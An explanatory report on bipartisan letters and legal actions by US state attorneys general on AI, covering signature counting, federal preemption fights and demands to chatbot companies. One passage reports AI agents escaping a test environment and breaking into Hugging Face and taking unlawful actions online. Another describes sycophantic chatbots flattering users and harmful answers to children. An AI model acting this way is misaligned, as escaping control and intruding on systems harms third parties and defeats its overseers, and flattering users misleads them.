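# Joint letters and legal actions on AI by US state attorneys general

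## How joint letters are made and how signatures are counted

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state. The District of Columbia and the five US territories each have one too, for a total of 56 offices, or jurisdictions. Since 2023, Democratic and Republican attorneys general have sent joint letters about artificial intelligence to Congress and AI companies. By late 2026, groups of them were also investigating AI companies and taking them to court.

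Joint letters are usually reported by the number of attorneys general who signed them. In May 2025, 40 signed a letter opposing a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, and that August, 44 signed one warning AI companies about child safety. These counts are easy to misread because they depend on how the letter came about and on which jurisdictions the person counting treated as states.

### What an attorney general can do to a company

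Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses one in Maine, and the state supreme court appoints one in Tennessee. An elected attorney general does not answer to the governor, so a signature commits only that office. Florida's attorney general, for instance, did not sign a November 2025 letter opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, even though Governor Ron DeSantis publicly rejected the ban, according to the law firm Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*.

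Attorneys general usually act against companies under consumer protection law. Every state forbids unfair or deceptive business practices in some form, and the attorney general can sue a company for them, ask a court to order it to stop, and seek civil penalties or refunds. Before suing, an attorney general can usually issue a civil investigative demand, a legally binding order to hand over documents or answers. None of this requires a law about AI. Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul's office took the view in *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025) that existing bans on unfair and deceptive practices already apply to AI tools and services. Each office enforces only its own state's law, but chatbot companies operate nationwide, which is one reason for attorneys general to act together.

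A joint letter uses none of these powers. It is one text signed by several attorneys general, and neither Congress nor a company has a legal duty to answer it. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the nonpartisan body that sent the August 2025 letter to AI companies, noted that the letter "does not propose specific enforcement actions". The signers of another letter, in December 2025, asked companies to commit to changes by January 16, 2026, according to the State of Connecticut, but a company would not have broken the law merely by missing that date. If a company ignored a civil investigative demand, however, an attorney general could ask a judge to enforce it.

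A letter can put companies on notice. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's note on the December letter, describes a warning that flattering or delusional chatbot answers may make the companies liable under existing state law. A company that has received such a warning will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know of the risk. Each attorney general would still have to bring a case and win it, and signing a letter doesn't commit them to try.

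### From draft to letterhead

NAAG circulates many of these letters, and its procedure explains a good deal of what a count can mean. In the version of May 2026, NAAG sets out these steps:

1. At least two Democratic and two Republican attorneys general sponsor a draft. They give NAAG the draft and a "Dear Colleague" letter that sums it up, and they set a deadline at least ten business days away.
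2. NAAG sends the packet to all attorneys general and to the staff who have authority to sign for them. From then on nobody may change the text, "even grammatically". Any change means a new circulation and voids every signature on the old one.
3. Each office logs in and marks "confirm" or "reject" for its jurisdiction. NAAG keeps an image of each attorney general's signature for use on later letters.
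4. At the deadline NAAG counts. If 36 have signed, it puts the letter on its letterhead, sends it to the recipients and coordinates the press releases. The result is a NAAG policy letter. If fewer have signed, NAAG returns the letter to the sponsors, with their seals at the top and the signatures attached, and its role ends. The sponsors may then send it themselves.

In the February 2024 version NAAG collected signatures by form or email, but the sponsorship rule, the deadline and the threshold were the same.

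NAAG explains the threshold of 36 by saying that it advocates only on issues with bipartisan support from a majority of attorneys general. Thirty-six is 64% of the 56 jurisdictions, well above a bare majority. Neither party could have reached it alone in 2025, when Democrats held 23 of the offices in the states and the District and Republicans held 28. Even with all five territories, Republicans would have had only 33.

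Attorneys general cannot negotiate changes to a draft once NAAG has circulated it, so one who agrees with most of it must sign the whole text, decline to sign or write separately. The final count does not show this partial agreement. Because an authorised member of staff can press "confirm", a signature is much better evidence that the office consented to the text than of how strongly the attorney general feels about the matter.

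### Forty names in May 2025, 36 in November

The May 2025 letter opposed a ten-year federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) names the letter's four leaders, who fit NAAG's sponsorship rule: Republicans Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire, and Democrats Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont. With Illinois added, the list in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) comes to 40: 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands.

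All 23 Democratic attorneys general in office, including the District of Columbia's, signed the letter, along with 15 of the 28 Republicans and two territorial officials.

In November, when Congress was again discussing a similar ban, NAAG announced a second letter with 36 signatures. Six of the May signers did not sign it: Arkansas, Colorado, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. Idaho and the Northern Mariana Islands were new. The signers were 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three territorial officials. Cohen Seglias reports the same split but lists the territorial officials as "independents". The bipartisan coalition was somewhat more Democratic than in May, because the Democrats had lost only Colorado while the Republicans had dropped from 15 to 11.

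The November letter had exactly the 36 signatories it needed, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. NAAG's procedure refers to "36 signatory states", but in practice each territory counts as one. American Samoa, with about 50,000 people, counts as much as California.

A missing signature does not mean that an attorney general supported the ban. Colorado's Phil Weiser is the clearest case. In his own letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he urged the leaders of Congress to reject a "blanket and broad moratorium", as his colleagues had. He added that a strong federal framework should, in most areas, override state law and leave state attorneys general to enforce the federal standards. He did not say why he didn't sign the joint letter, but a position with that many parts is hard to fit into a text that nobody may edit. Arkansas's attorney general,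 Tim Griffin, had praised the removal of the earlier ban, according to Cohen Seglias. Oklahoma's, Gentner Drummond, joined 43 others in May 2026 in opposing a children's online safety bill, partly because it would override state laws on AI chatbots, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond encourages Congress to support stronger online protections for children* (2026).

NAAG's two lists of signers for the November letter differ by one state. Its press release includes Nevada, but its index page for the letter, NAAG (2025), which lists signers by postal code, has NE, for Nebraska, instead of NV. Nevada is almost certainly right. The Illinois Attorney General lists Nevada, and so does North Carolina, one of the four lead states, in a release reproduced in NC Political News' *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban*. Cohen Seglias also put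 Nebraska among the states that did not join. The total is 36 either way, but Nevada's attorney general is a Democrat and Nebraska's is a Republican, so the wrong code would change the party split from 22 Democrats and 11 Republicans to 21 and 12.

### Why reports of one letter disagree

Press offices and reporters gave at least four different totals for the May 2025 letter. StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium* gives 40. Illinois Attorney General Raoul's office announced a coalition of 39 but named 39 attorneys general besides him, so its total left him out. State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs* gives 37, which is correct if only states are counted. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Group of State AGs Press Congress to Nix 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) gives 49, which matches no way of counting the list and may be a typo for 40.

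Much of the remaining disagreement between counts comes from how reports use the word "state". Riley's *AGs Urge Congress To Reject Trump's Ban On State AI Laws* (2025) correctly gave 32 states for the November letter. *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star, gave 35 states and the District of Columbia, which is correct only if the three territories are counted as states. MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025) gave 37, citing Connecticut's attorney general, but no obvious way of counting produces that number.

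The December 2025 letter to AI companies had 42 signatures. At most 40 came from states, since WRNJ Radio's list of signers includes American Samoa and the District of Columbia. Fox Rothschild's headline uses the number 40, but 9to5Mac's *Apple among companies warned by 42 Attorneys General* attributed the signatures to 42 states.

Signature counts for the same letter sometimes differ because one list is incomplete. On January 23, 2026, a group of attorneys general wrote to xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, about sexual images of real people. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026) lists 33 signers. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) and the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) both list 35. Maryland's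 list lacks Delaware and South Dakota. All three releases carry the same date, so Maryland was probably working from a slightly earlier list.

### The letters from September 2023 to January 2026

The series begins close to unanimity. On September 5, 2023 the attorneys general of all 50 states, the District and three territories wrote to congressional leaders about AI and child sexual abuse material. NAAG (2023) lists all 54. (Even here the labels slipped: Law360's *All 50 State AGs Urge Congress To Help Protect Kids From AI* has four territories, evidently counting the District as one.)

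The signers wanted Congress first to appoint an expert commission to study how people can use AI to exploit children, and then to pass laws to prevent it, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rosenblum to Congress* (2023). *Prosecutors in all 50 states urge Congress to strengthen tools* (2023), an Associated Press report in West Hawaii Today, says they particularly wanted existing restrictions on child sexual abuse material to explicitly cover AI-generated images.

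Representative Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, later sponsored the Child Exploitation and Artificial Intelligence Expert Commission Act of 2024, with 16 co-sponsors from both parties. NAAG (2024) writes that the bill "was authored following" the letter, which establishes only the order of events. The letter probably had some influence, since the bill would create the kind of commission the attorneys general had requested. In June 2024, nine months after their first letter, 44 of them endorsed the bill and were still hoping for "the creation and work of this commission".

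The table includes a letter if it is mainly about AI, is addressed to Congress or to companies that make AI systems, and was signed by attorneys general from more than half of the 56 jurisdictions.

| Date | Addressee | Subject | Signatures | Share of 56 | Democrats / Republicans / territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Congress | AI and child sexual abuse material | 54 | 96% | 24 / 27 / 3 |
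| June 2024 | House leaders and the bill's sponsor | Bill for an expert commission on AI and child exploitation | 44 | 79% | 23 / 19 / 2 |
| May 2025 | Congress | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | 40 | 71% | 23 / 15 / 2 |
| August 2025 | AI companies | Chatbots and children | 44 | 79% | 18 / 24 / 2 |
| November 2025 | Congress | Renewed proposal for a ban on state AI laws | 36 | 64% | 22 / 11 / 3 |
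| December 2025 | 13 AI companies | Flattering and delusional chatbot answers | 42 | 75% | not known |
| January 2026 | xAI | Sexual images of real people made with Grok | 35 | 63% | 22 / 10 / 3 |

The size rule excludes letters such as the one six attorneys general sent to Senate leaders on June 23, 2025, which Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025) describes. All six were Democrats who had already signed the May letter, so their small number doesn't show that support shrank. The addressee rule excludes a bipartisan letter to the Federal Communications Commission about overriding state AI laws, which the National Law Review mentions. The May 2026 letter that Drummond joined is also excluded, because it covers social media and gaming as well as AI chatbots.

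The drop from 54 signatures to 35 in the table doesn't show that the coalition is shrinking, partly because the signers were agreeing to different things. Asking for a study of child abuse images carried little political risk for an attorney general of either party, while a Republican took more risk by opposing a ban that fellow Republicans in Congress were promoting. In August 2025, 24 Republicans signed the letter about chatbots and children, compared with 15 and 11 for the two letters about state AI laws. Five Democrats who had signed in May did not sign in August. The total then went from 44 to 36 to 42 within about four months. These changes seem to reflect the letters' subjects much more than a trend over time.

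The May and November 2025 letters come closest to a repeated measurement, but their texts and some of their sponsors differed.

Elections also change the party columns, even when nobody's view of AI has changed. Pennsylvania counts as Democratic in the first two rows and as Republican from 2025, when Dave Sunday, a Republican, took office. Virginia switched from Republican to Democratic in January 2026.

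The January 2026 total is one short of NAAG's threshold of 36, but the comparison is misleading because the threshold applies only to letters that NAAG circulates. The announcements from North Carolina, Maryland and Wisconsin do not mention NAAG, and an attorney general can organise a letter without it.

Outsiders seldom see drafts that fail. Under the 2024 procedure, NAAG kept a running tally on a page open only to attorneys general's staff, and cleared it when a letter missed the threshold. The sponsors could then publish the letter under their own seals or drop it quietly. A NAAG policy letter therefore has at least 36 signatures, and the ten most recent that NAAG displays, mostly on subjects such as robocalls and court security, have between 40 and 50. If support for a position on AI fell to 30 offices, NAAG would not issue a letter on it, and there would probably be no letter at all.

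## Letters to Congress on who may regulate AI

Since May 2025, the attorneys general's letters to Congress on AI have mostly concerned preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. The signers have generally welcomed the idea of federal AI rules, but they object to losing state laws for little or nothing in return and to losing the power to enforce whatever rules remain.

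### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans added the ten-year moratorium to President Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025. The bill also set aside $500 million for the federal government to adopt AI, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the moratorium at a committee hearing by arguing that no agency working in every state could comply with the 1,000 AI bills then pending in state legislatures, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*, a Reuters report. Google called the moratorium "an important first step".

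Forty attorneys general answered on May 16. They called it "irresponsible" to block all state action while Congress failed to act, and they listed kinds of state law that the moratorium would put at risk. California, for example, had made it a crime to generate sexually explicit AI images of people without their consent, banned unauthorized deepfakes in political advertising, and barred health care networks from using AI instead of doctors to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, according to KSL.

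The signers also cited a June 2023 comment from 23 attorneys general to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that was gathering views on AI policy. Those attorneys general wanted independent standards for testing and auditing AI, and "concurrent enforcement authority" for the states, according to IAPP's *State attorneys general call for federal AI regulation* (2023). Concurrent authority would let both federal and state officials enforce the same federal rules.

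The House passed the bill on May 22 with the moratorium still in it. Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority, so Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. On June 23 the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont wrote to the Senate's leaders, mostly about privacy. According to Fox Rothschild's summary, they argued that state privacy laws already dealt with many of the harms AI could cause, and that people could not wait a decade for Congress to act. They also thought complaints about a patchwork of state laws were overstated, because states work together and build on one another's legislation.

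On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and the bill became law without it.

### What the letter contributed to the 99–1 vote

Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that the Senate voted after state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties had "rallied against the measure". eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* also lists consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents. Both articles establish this order of events, but neither shows that the letter changed anyone's vote.

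The House passed the moratorium six days after 40 attorneys general, 15 of them Republicans, sent their letter against it. This is evidence that the letter alone did not have a large effect. The evidence is weakened by the fact that members were voting on an entire tax bill. At least one Republican who voted for the bill, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, later said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium.

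Opposition to the moratorium grew before the Senate voted. Representative Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, later counted 260 state lawmakers among its public opponents. In late June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop it. Republican senators probably had more reason to listen to these governors than to a letter signed mostly by Democrats.

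The 99 votes also exaggerate how many senators opposed the moratorium. Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove it, four Republicans were enough, and it is more useful to ask what persuaded those few.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most important of them. She had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with some exceptions, but then withdrew her support and proposed the amendment that passed. She said that the compromise could let big technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives, and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states'. The attorneys general's letter, which Tennessee's attorney general had co-led, made much the same argument and may well have influenced her, but governors and child safety campaigners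 were also pressing her party. Josh Hawley, another Republican who had promised to fight the moratorium, represented Missouri, whose attorney general had not signed the letter.

The letter was probably one of several things that helped defeat the moratorium. It came early, Republicans signed it, and it gave senators examples of popular laws that the moratorium would block. There is no good evidence that the moratorium would have survived without it.

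### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, Republican leaders again sought preemption and considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. This time, Trump publicly backed the effort.

Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress on November 25 to oppose it. According to NAAG, they stressed the dangers of scams and harmful chatbot conversations, particularly for children and older people. They cited state laws against explicit deepfakes, deceiving voters, setting rents by algorithm and spam calls. They added that 20 states had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let people opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

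These are mostly narrow laws against familiar harms, and few supporters of preemption campaign against them by name. Laws that regulate how companies build or use AI in general are harder cases. In a separate letter, the California Attorney General defended one such state law, which is meant to guard against catastrophic harm through new transparency and reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models.

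In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders would look for another place for the measure, and the final defense bill did not include it. Again, others objected too, including some Republican governors and members of Congress, and the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. The attorneys general sent their letter only about a week before Scalise spoke, so its effect is even harder to separate from everyone else's than in the summer.

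On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to pressure the states instead. He directed the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

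The task force dates from January 9, 2026. It cannot cancel a state law itself. According to *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, by the law firm Baker Botts, the Commerce Department must first refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must then sue, and a court must grant an injunction.

The Justice Department has since intervened in at least two cases that Elon Musk's company xAI brought:

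- **Colorado.** xAI sued on April 9 over a 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department moved to join the suit later that month. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.
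- **Minnesota.** In August the department backed xAI's challenge to the state's ban on "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. A federal judge was then considering an injunction, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

It isn't clear how much of this is the task force's work. The Justice Department did not answer when reporters asked whether the Colorado case was part of that work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

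No court had ruled on the Colorado law when the state replaced it on May 14 with a weaker one based on notifying people. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Colorado's attorney general had asked the legislature to revise the law months before. The Minnesota case matters more for the attorneys general's argument because the federal government was supporting a company that wanted to block a law against explicit deepfakes, the kind of law NAAG had listed first among the states' achievements.

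On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, also proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's when they conflict. Colorado had already repealed the law that the FTC used as its example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The Federal Communications Commission considered preemption as well, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*).

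The order has not stopped states from legislating. Six months after Trump signed it, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to Newsday's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. At the end of November, it was still unclear, according to Broadband Breakfast, whether the task force or the FTC would get a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

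### The case for preemption, and Weiser's position

The administration argues mainly that having many different rules is costly. The US attorney general quoted Trump's warning that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" would be hardest on start-ups in *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department memo that created the task force.

In January 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and other groups sent Congress the *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*. They asked Congress to override certain AI-specific state laws for a limited time while it worked out a national framework. In their view, existing laws and federal agencies would still regulate AI. They argued that large companies can absorb the cost of complying with vague and inconsistent state rules but new competitors often can't.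 They also worried that a few states could end up setting national standards, because AI systems operate across state borders.

The point about a few states is the stronger of the two. If a developer changes its model to satisfy California, people in Texas get the changed model even though they had no vote on it. The six attorneys general replied in 2025 that states build on one another's laws. That is a fair answer to the complaint about 50 different regimes, but it makes this problem worse, because the states that legislate first set the pattern for the rest.

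The weakness in R Street's proposal is that companies would get uniformity immediately, before Congress acts, and so would lose one of their main reasons to want a federal law. Congress could then let the pause continue or extend it.

Colorado's Phil Weiser took a position between the two camps in his separate letter of November 2025. He accepted that state action risked "a patchwork quilt of obligations", and cited his own state's law as one that put unnecessary costs on businesses using AI in areas such as hiring. He would support preemption only if Congress first passed strong, enforceable rules tailored to the risks in different sectors. He had proposed the same arrangement for data privacy in 2019, modeled on the Dodd-Frank financial reform law.

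Weiser objected that a broad moratorium would come without any such rules and might give companies immunity. He pointed to social media companies, which were fighting state lawsuits over children's mental health by invoking Section 230, a federal liability shield that Congress wrote "at a very different time and for very different purposes".

His test is useful for judging the bills that followed because it covers both what Congress would put in place of the state laws and who could enforce it. The 2025 moratorium fails the first part because it offers no replacement. R Street's pause also fails that part, at least until Congress finishes the framework.

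### Children's safety bills in 2026

In 2026, preemption was also an issue in bills to protect children online. Forty attorneys general urged Congress on February 10 to reject the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act in favour of the Senate's, partly because of how the House version would affect state laws, according to NAAG's *40 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Congress to Advance the Senate* (2026).

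Forty-four of them opposed a broader House bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, on May 26. The bill would preempt state laws on social media, obscenity, gaming platforms and AI chatbots, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General. The signers objected that it would also let the federal government intervene in ways that could restrict state enforcement, NAAG reported. They also found its protections too weak, since it lacked the Senate bill's comprehensive duty of care, which would require platforms to act in the best interests of minors.

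Nineteen Republicans signed the KIDS Act letter, more than signed either letter against a general ban on state AI laws. They included the attorneys general of Alabama, Georgia, Missouri, Nebraska, West Virginia and Wyoming, who had signed neither of the earlier letters. Republican attorneys general seem more willing to resist preemption when the state laws at stake protect children, although the KIDS Act also covers much more than AI, which may explain some of the difference. On November 4, NAAG announced another letter to Congress on children's online safety, with 45 signers.

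### The Great American AI Act and the September letter

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it paired preemption with federal rules. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to prepare risk plans before release, and it would protect whistleblowers. For three years, it would also override state laws on AI model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

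Critics thought the exchange was a bad one. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the provision's term "development" could cover laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, and that companies would use the provision to challenge laws in court that it wasn't meant to reach, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the proposal was the best federal safety framework for advanced AI so far, but that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

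The attorneys general do not seem to have sent a joint letter on this draft. On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office still presented the bill as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". But it would bar new state obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI. The bill would leave most of the laws in the November 2025 letter alone, but California's reporting requirements fall in the area where it would restrict states.

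In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their own agents had also taken unlawful actions on the open internet. Twenty-six attorneys general responded in the next letter, dated September 23, by asking Congress to regulate the industry immediately. They blamed the incidents partly on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for reaching goals. In their view, this method leads models to take reckless measures.

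The attorneys general wanted federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents, with the findings made public, and safety decisions made by experienced people free from pressure to maximise profit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They also asked for international cooperation to slow AI's advance and prevent harmful superintelligence. They wanted any law to prohibit preemption of state law and give state officials full authority to enforce it.

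The September letter went much further than the earlier ones and lost nearly all Republican support. Every Democratic attorney general signed it, but the only Republican to sign was Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond. None of the 11 Republicans who had defended state AI laws the previous November joined him. An attorney general can oppose preemption and still want little regulation from anyone, whereas the September signers were asking for a large new federal role. A Republican-led group did respond to the break-in by sending its own demand to OpenAI.

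Weiser also signed, although he had accepted preemption in principle ten months earlier. He may have changed his mind, or he may have supported the rest of the letter enough to sign despite disagreeing with one clause.

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, as *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes.

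Trahan has proposed a change that would bring the bill closer to the attorneys general's position. In a November 19 summary, she called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. The September letter may have encouraged this, but so may the November election, which gave her party control of the next House. A floor would still be preemption, which the September signers wanted Congress to prohibit altogether, but it would meet most of their practical concern if courts and agencies agreed with the states about which laws are more protective.

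## Letters to AI companies on chatbots and sexual images

While Congress debated who should regulate AI, the attorneys general also wrote to the companies. They sent three joint letters between August 2025 and January 2026, with 44, 42 and 35 signatures. The requests became much more specific after the first letter, but most of the changes companies made around that time have other likely causes. A fourth letter, to OpenAI, had only two signers, but they could oppose the company's restructuring in court, and they obtained written commitments on safety.

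### August 2025: a warning about children

In August 2025 the news agency Reuters published leaked guidelines on what Meta's chatbots could say to children. The guidelines allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. Two US senators demanded answers from Meta.

On August 25, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and 12 other recipients: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Google, Luka, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. The attorneys general also mentioned two lawsuits in the letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published in full. One alleged that a highly sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide, and the other that a Character.AI chatbot had suggested a teenager should kill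 his parents.

Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, one of the letter's leaders, thought the leaked guidelines were worse than a malfunction. He said in Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) that a malfunctioning algorithm can be fixed, but here people running a company had adopted rules that "affirmatively authorize grooming". The difference could matter in court because the signers had threatened companies that "knowingly harm kids", and an approved guideline is much better evidence of knowledge than a stray chatbot answer.

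The signers asked for little that anyone could check. They told companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator" and to err on the side of safety. They wrote that the chatbots' conduct appeared to break their jurisdictions' criminal laws and that companies had legal obligations to children as consumers. They named no statute and set no deadline.

Replika replied that it shared the attorneys general's commitment, had designed its product only for adults, and already screened users by age and filtered content, 404 Media reported. Meta declined to comment on the letter, according to *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, an Associated Press report published by WHYY.

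### December 2025: sixteen demands

The second letter, dated December 9, went to the same 13 recipients but covered adults as well as children. In the letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2025), the signers linked chatbots to a murder-suicide in Connecticut, the suicides of two teenagers, and the deaths of a 35-year-old in Florida and a 76-year-old from New Jersey, whom a flirtatious Meta chatbot had invited to New York. They also cited a chatbot's reassurance to a user that "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'", along with poisonings, domestic violence and hospitalizations for psychosis.

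The signers took these cases mostly from news reports and lawsuits, and in several of them the courts had yet to decide the chatbot's role in the death. The signers wrote to several companies, but eight of their ten examples involving children came from a report by the group ParentsTogether Action on children's accounts at just one, Character.AI.

The attorneys general objected to sycophantic and delusional outputs. They called a model sycophantic if it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by flattering users, validating their doubts or fueling their anger. They called an output delusional if it was "either false or likely to mislead the user", which included a chatbot presenting itself as human.

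The second definition is far too broad because it covers any factual mistake, and no company could honestly promise that its chatbot will never make one. Sycophancy is a more practical target because developers know one of its causes. Many developers train their models on people's ratings of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. The signers cited OpenAI's May 2025 account of how giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings can make sycophancy worse.

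They made 16 demands, some with several parts. The main ones were that companies should:

- test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, publish the results, and recall products if they cannot stop such outputs;
- submit to independent audits, and let outside researchers evaluate models before release and publish without the company's approval;
- keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where users type;
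- log incidents publicly, set response times (the signers suggested 24 hours for high-risk outputs) and notify users who saw harmful ones;
- make named executives responsible for these risks, and separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue;
- stop chatbots from encouraging grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents on children's accounts.

This time the signers also said the companies might be violating duties to warn users of risks, rules against defective products, consumer protection laws and laws on children's online privacy. Maryland and Vermont had statutes specifically about online products that children use. The signers added that many states make it a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime or to coerce someone into suicide, and that giving mental health advice without a license is illegal. Such laws are usually applied to people rather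 than software, so a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a developer is responsible for what its model writes.

Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news site, fairly described the letter as a threat of civil and criminal prosecution. It also described the letter as a response to Trump's executive order against state AI laws, but Trump signed the order two days after the letter's date.

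The attorneys general gave companies until January 16, 2026 to commit to the changes. They also asked the companies to schedule meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, two of the four lead states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Companies were asked to email their answers to staff in those two states, so a company could have made commitments without announcing them.

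### January 2026: sexual images made with Grok

A week after that deadline, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about its chatbot Grok. Grok could alter photographs that people had posted on X, xAI's social media platform, and users were telling it to "undress" women and children.

*Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General, cites an analysis that found Grok had generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a 24-hour period. The North Carolina Department of Justice cited a New York Times estimate of 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41 percent of them sexualized images of women. That is more than 8,000 sexualized images an hour, so the two estimates roughly agree. Neither is a count of illegal images, since a suggestive image can be lawful.

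xAI had come under pressure from several directions before the joint letter:

- **January 13:** Eight US senators wrote to X and other AI companies asking about such images, according to National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026).
- **The same week:** California opened an investigation, and on January 16 it sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop conduct that the sender considers illegal, as California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) records. Arizona had also opened an investigation by the time of the joint letter, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*.
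- **Mid-January:** xAI announced limits. It said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, and it restricted such images in places where they are illegal, according to the newspaper group CNHI.
- **The days before January 23:** Some of the attorneys general met the company. Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday said he was "encouraged by xAI's willingness to meet" in Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026).

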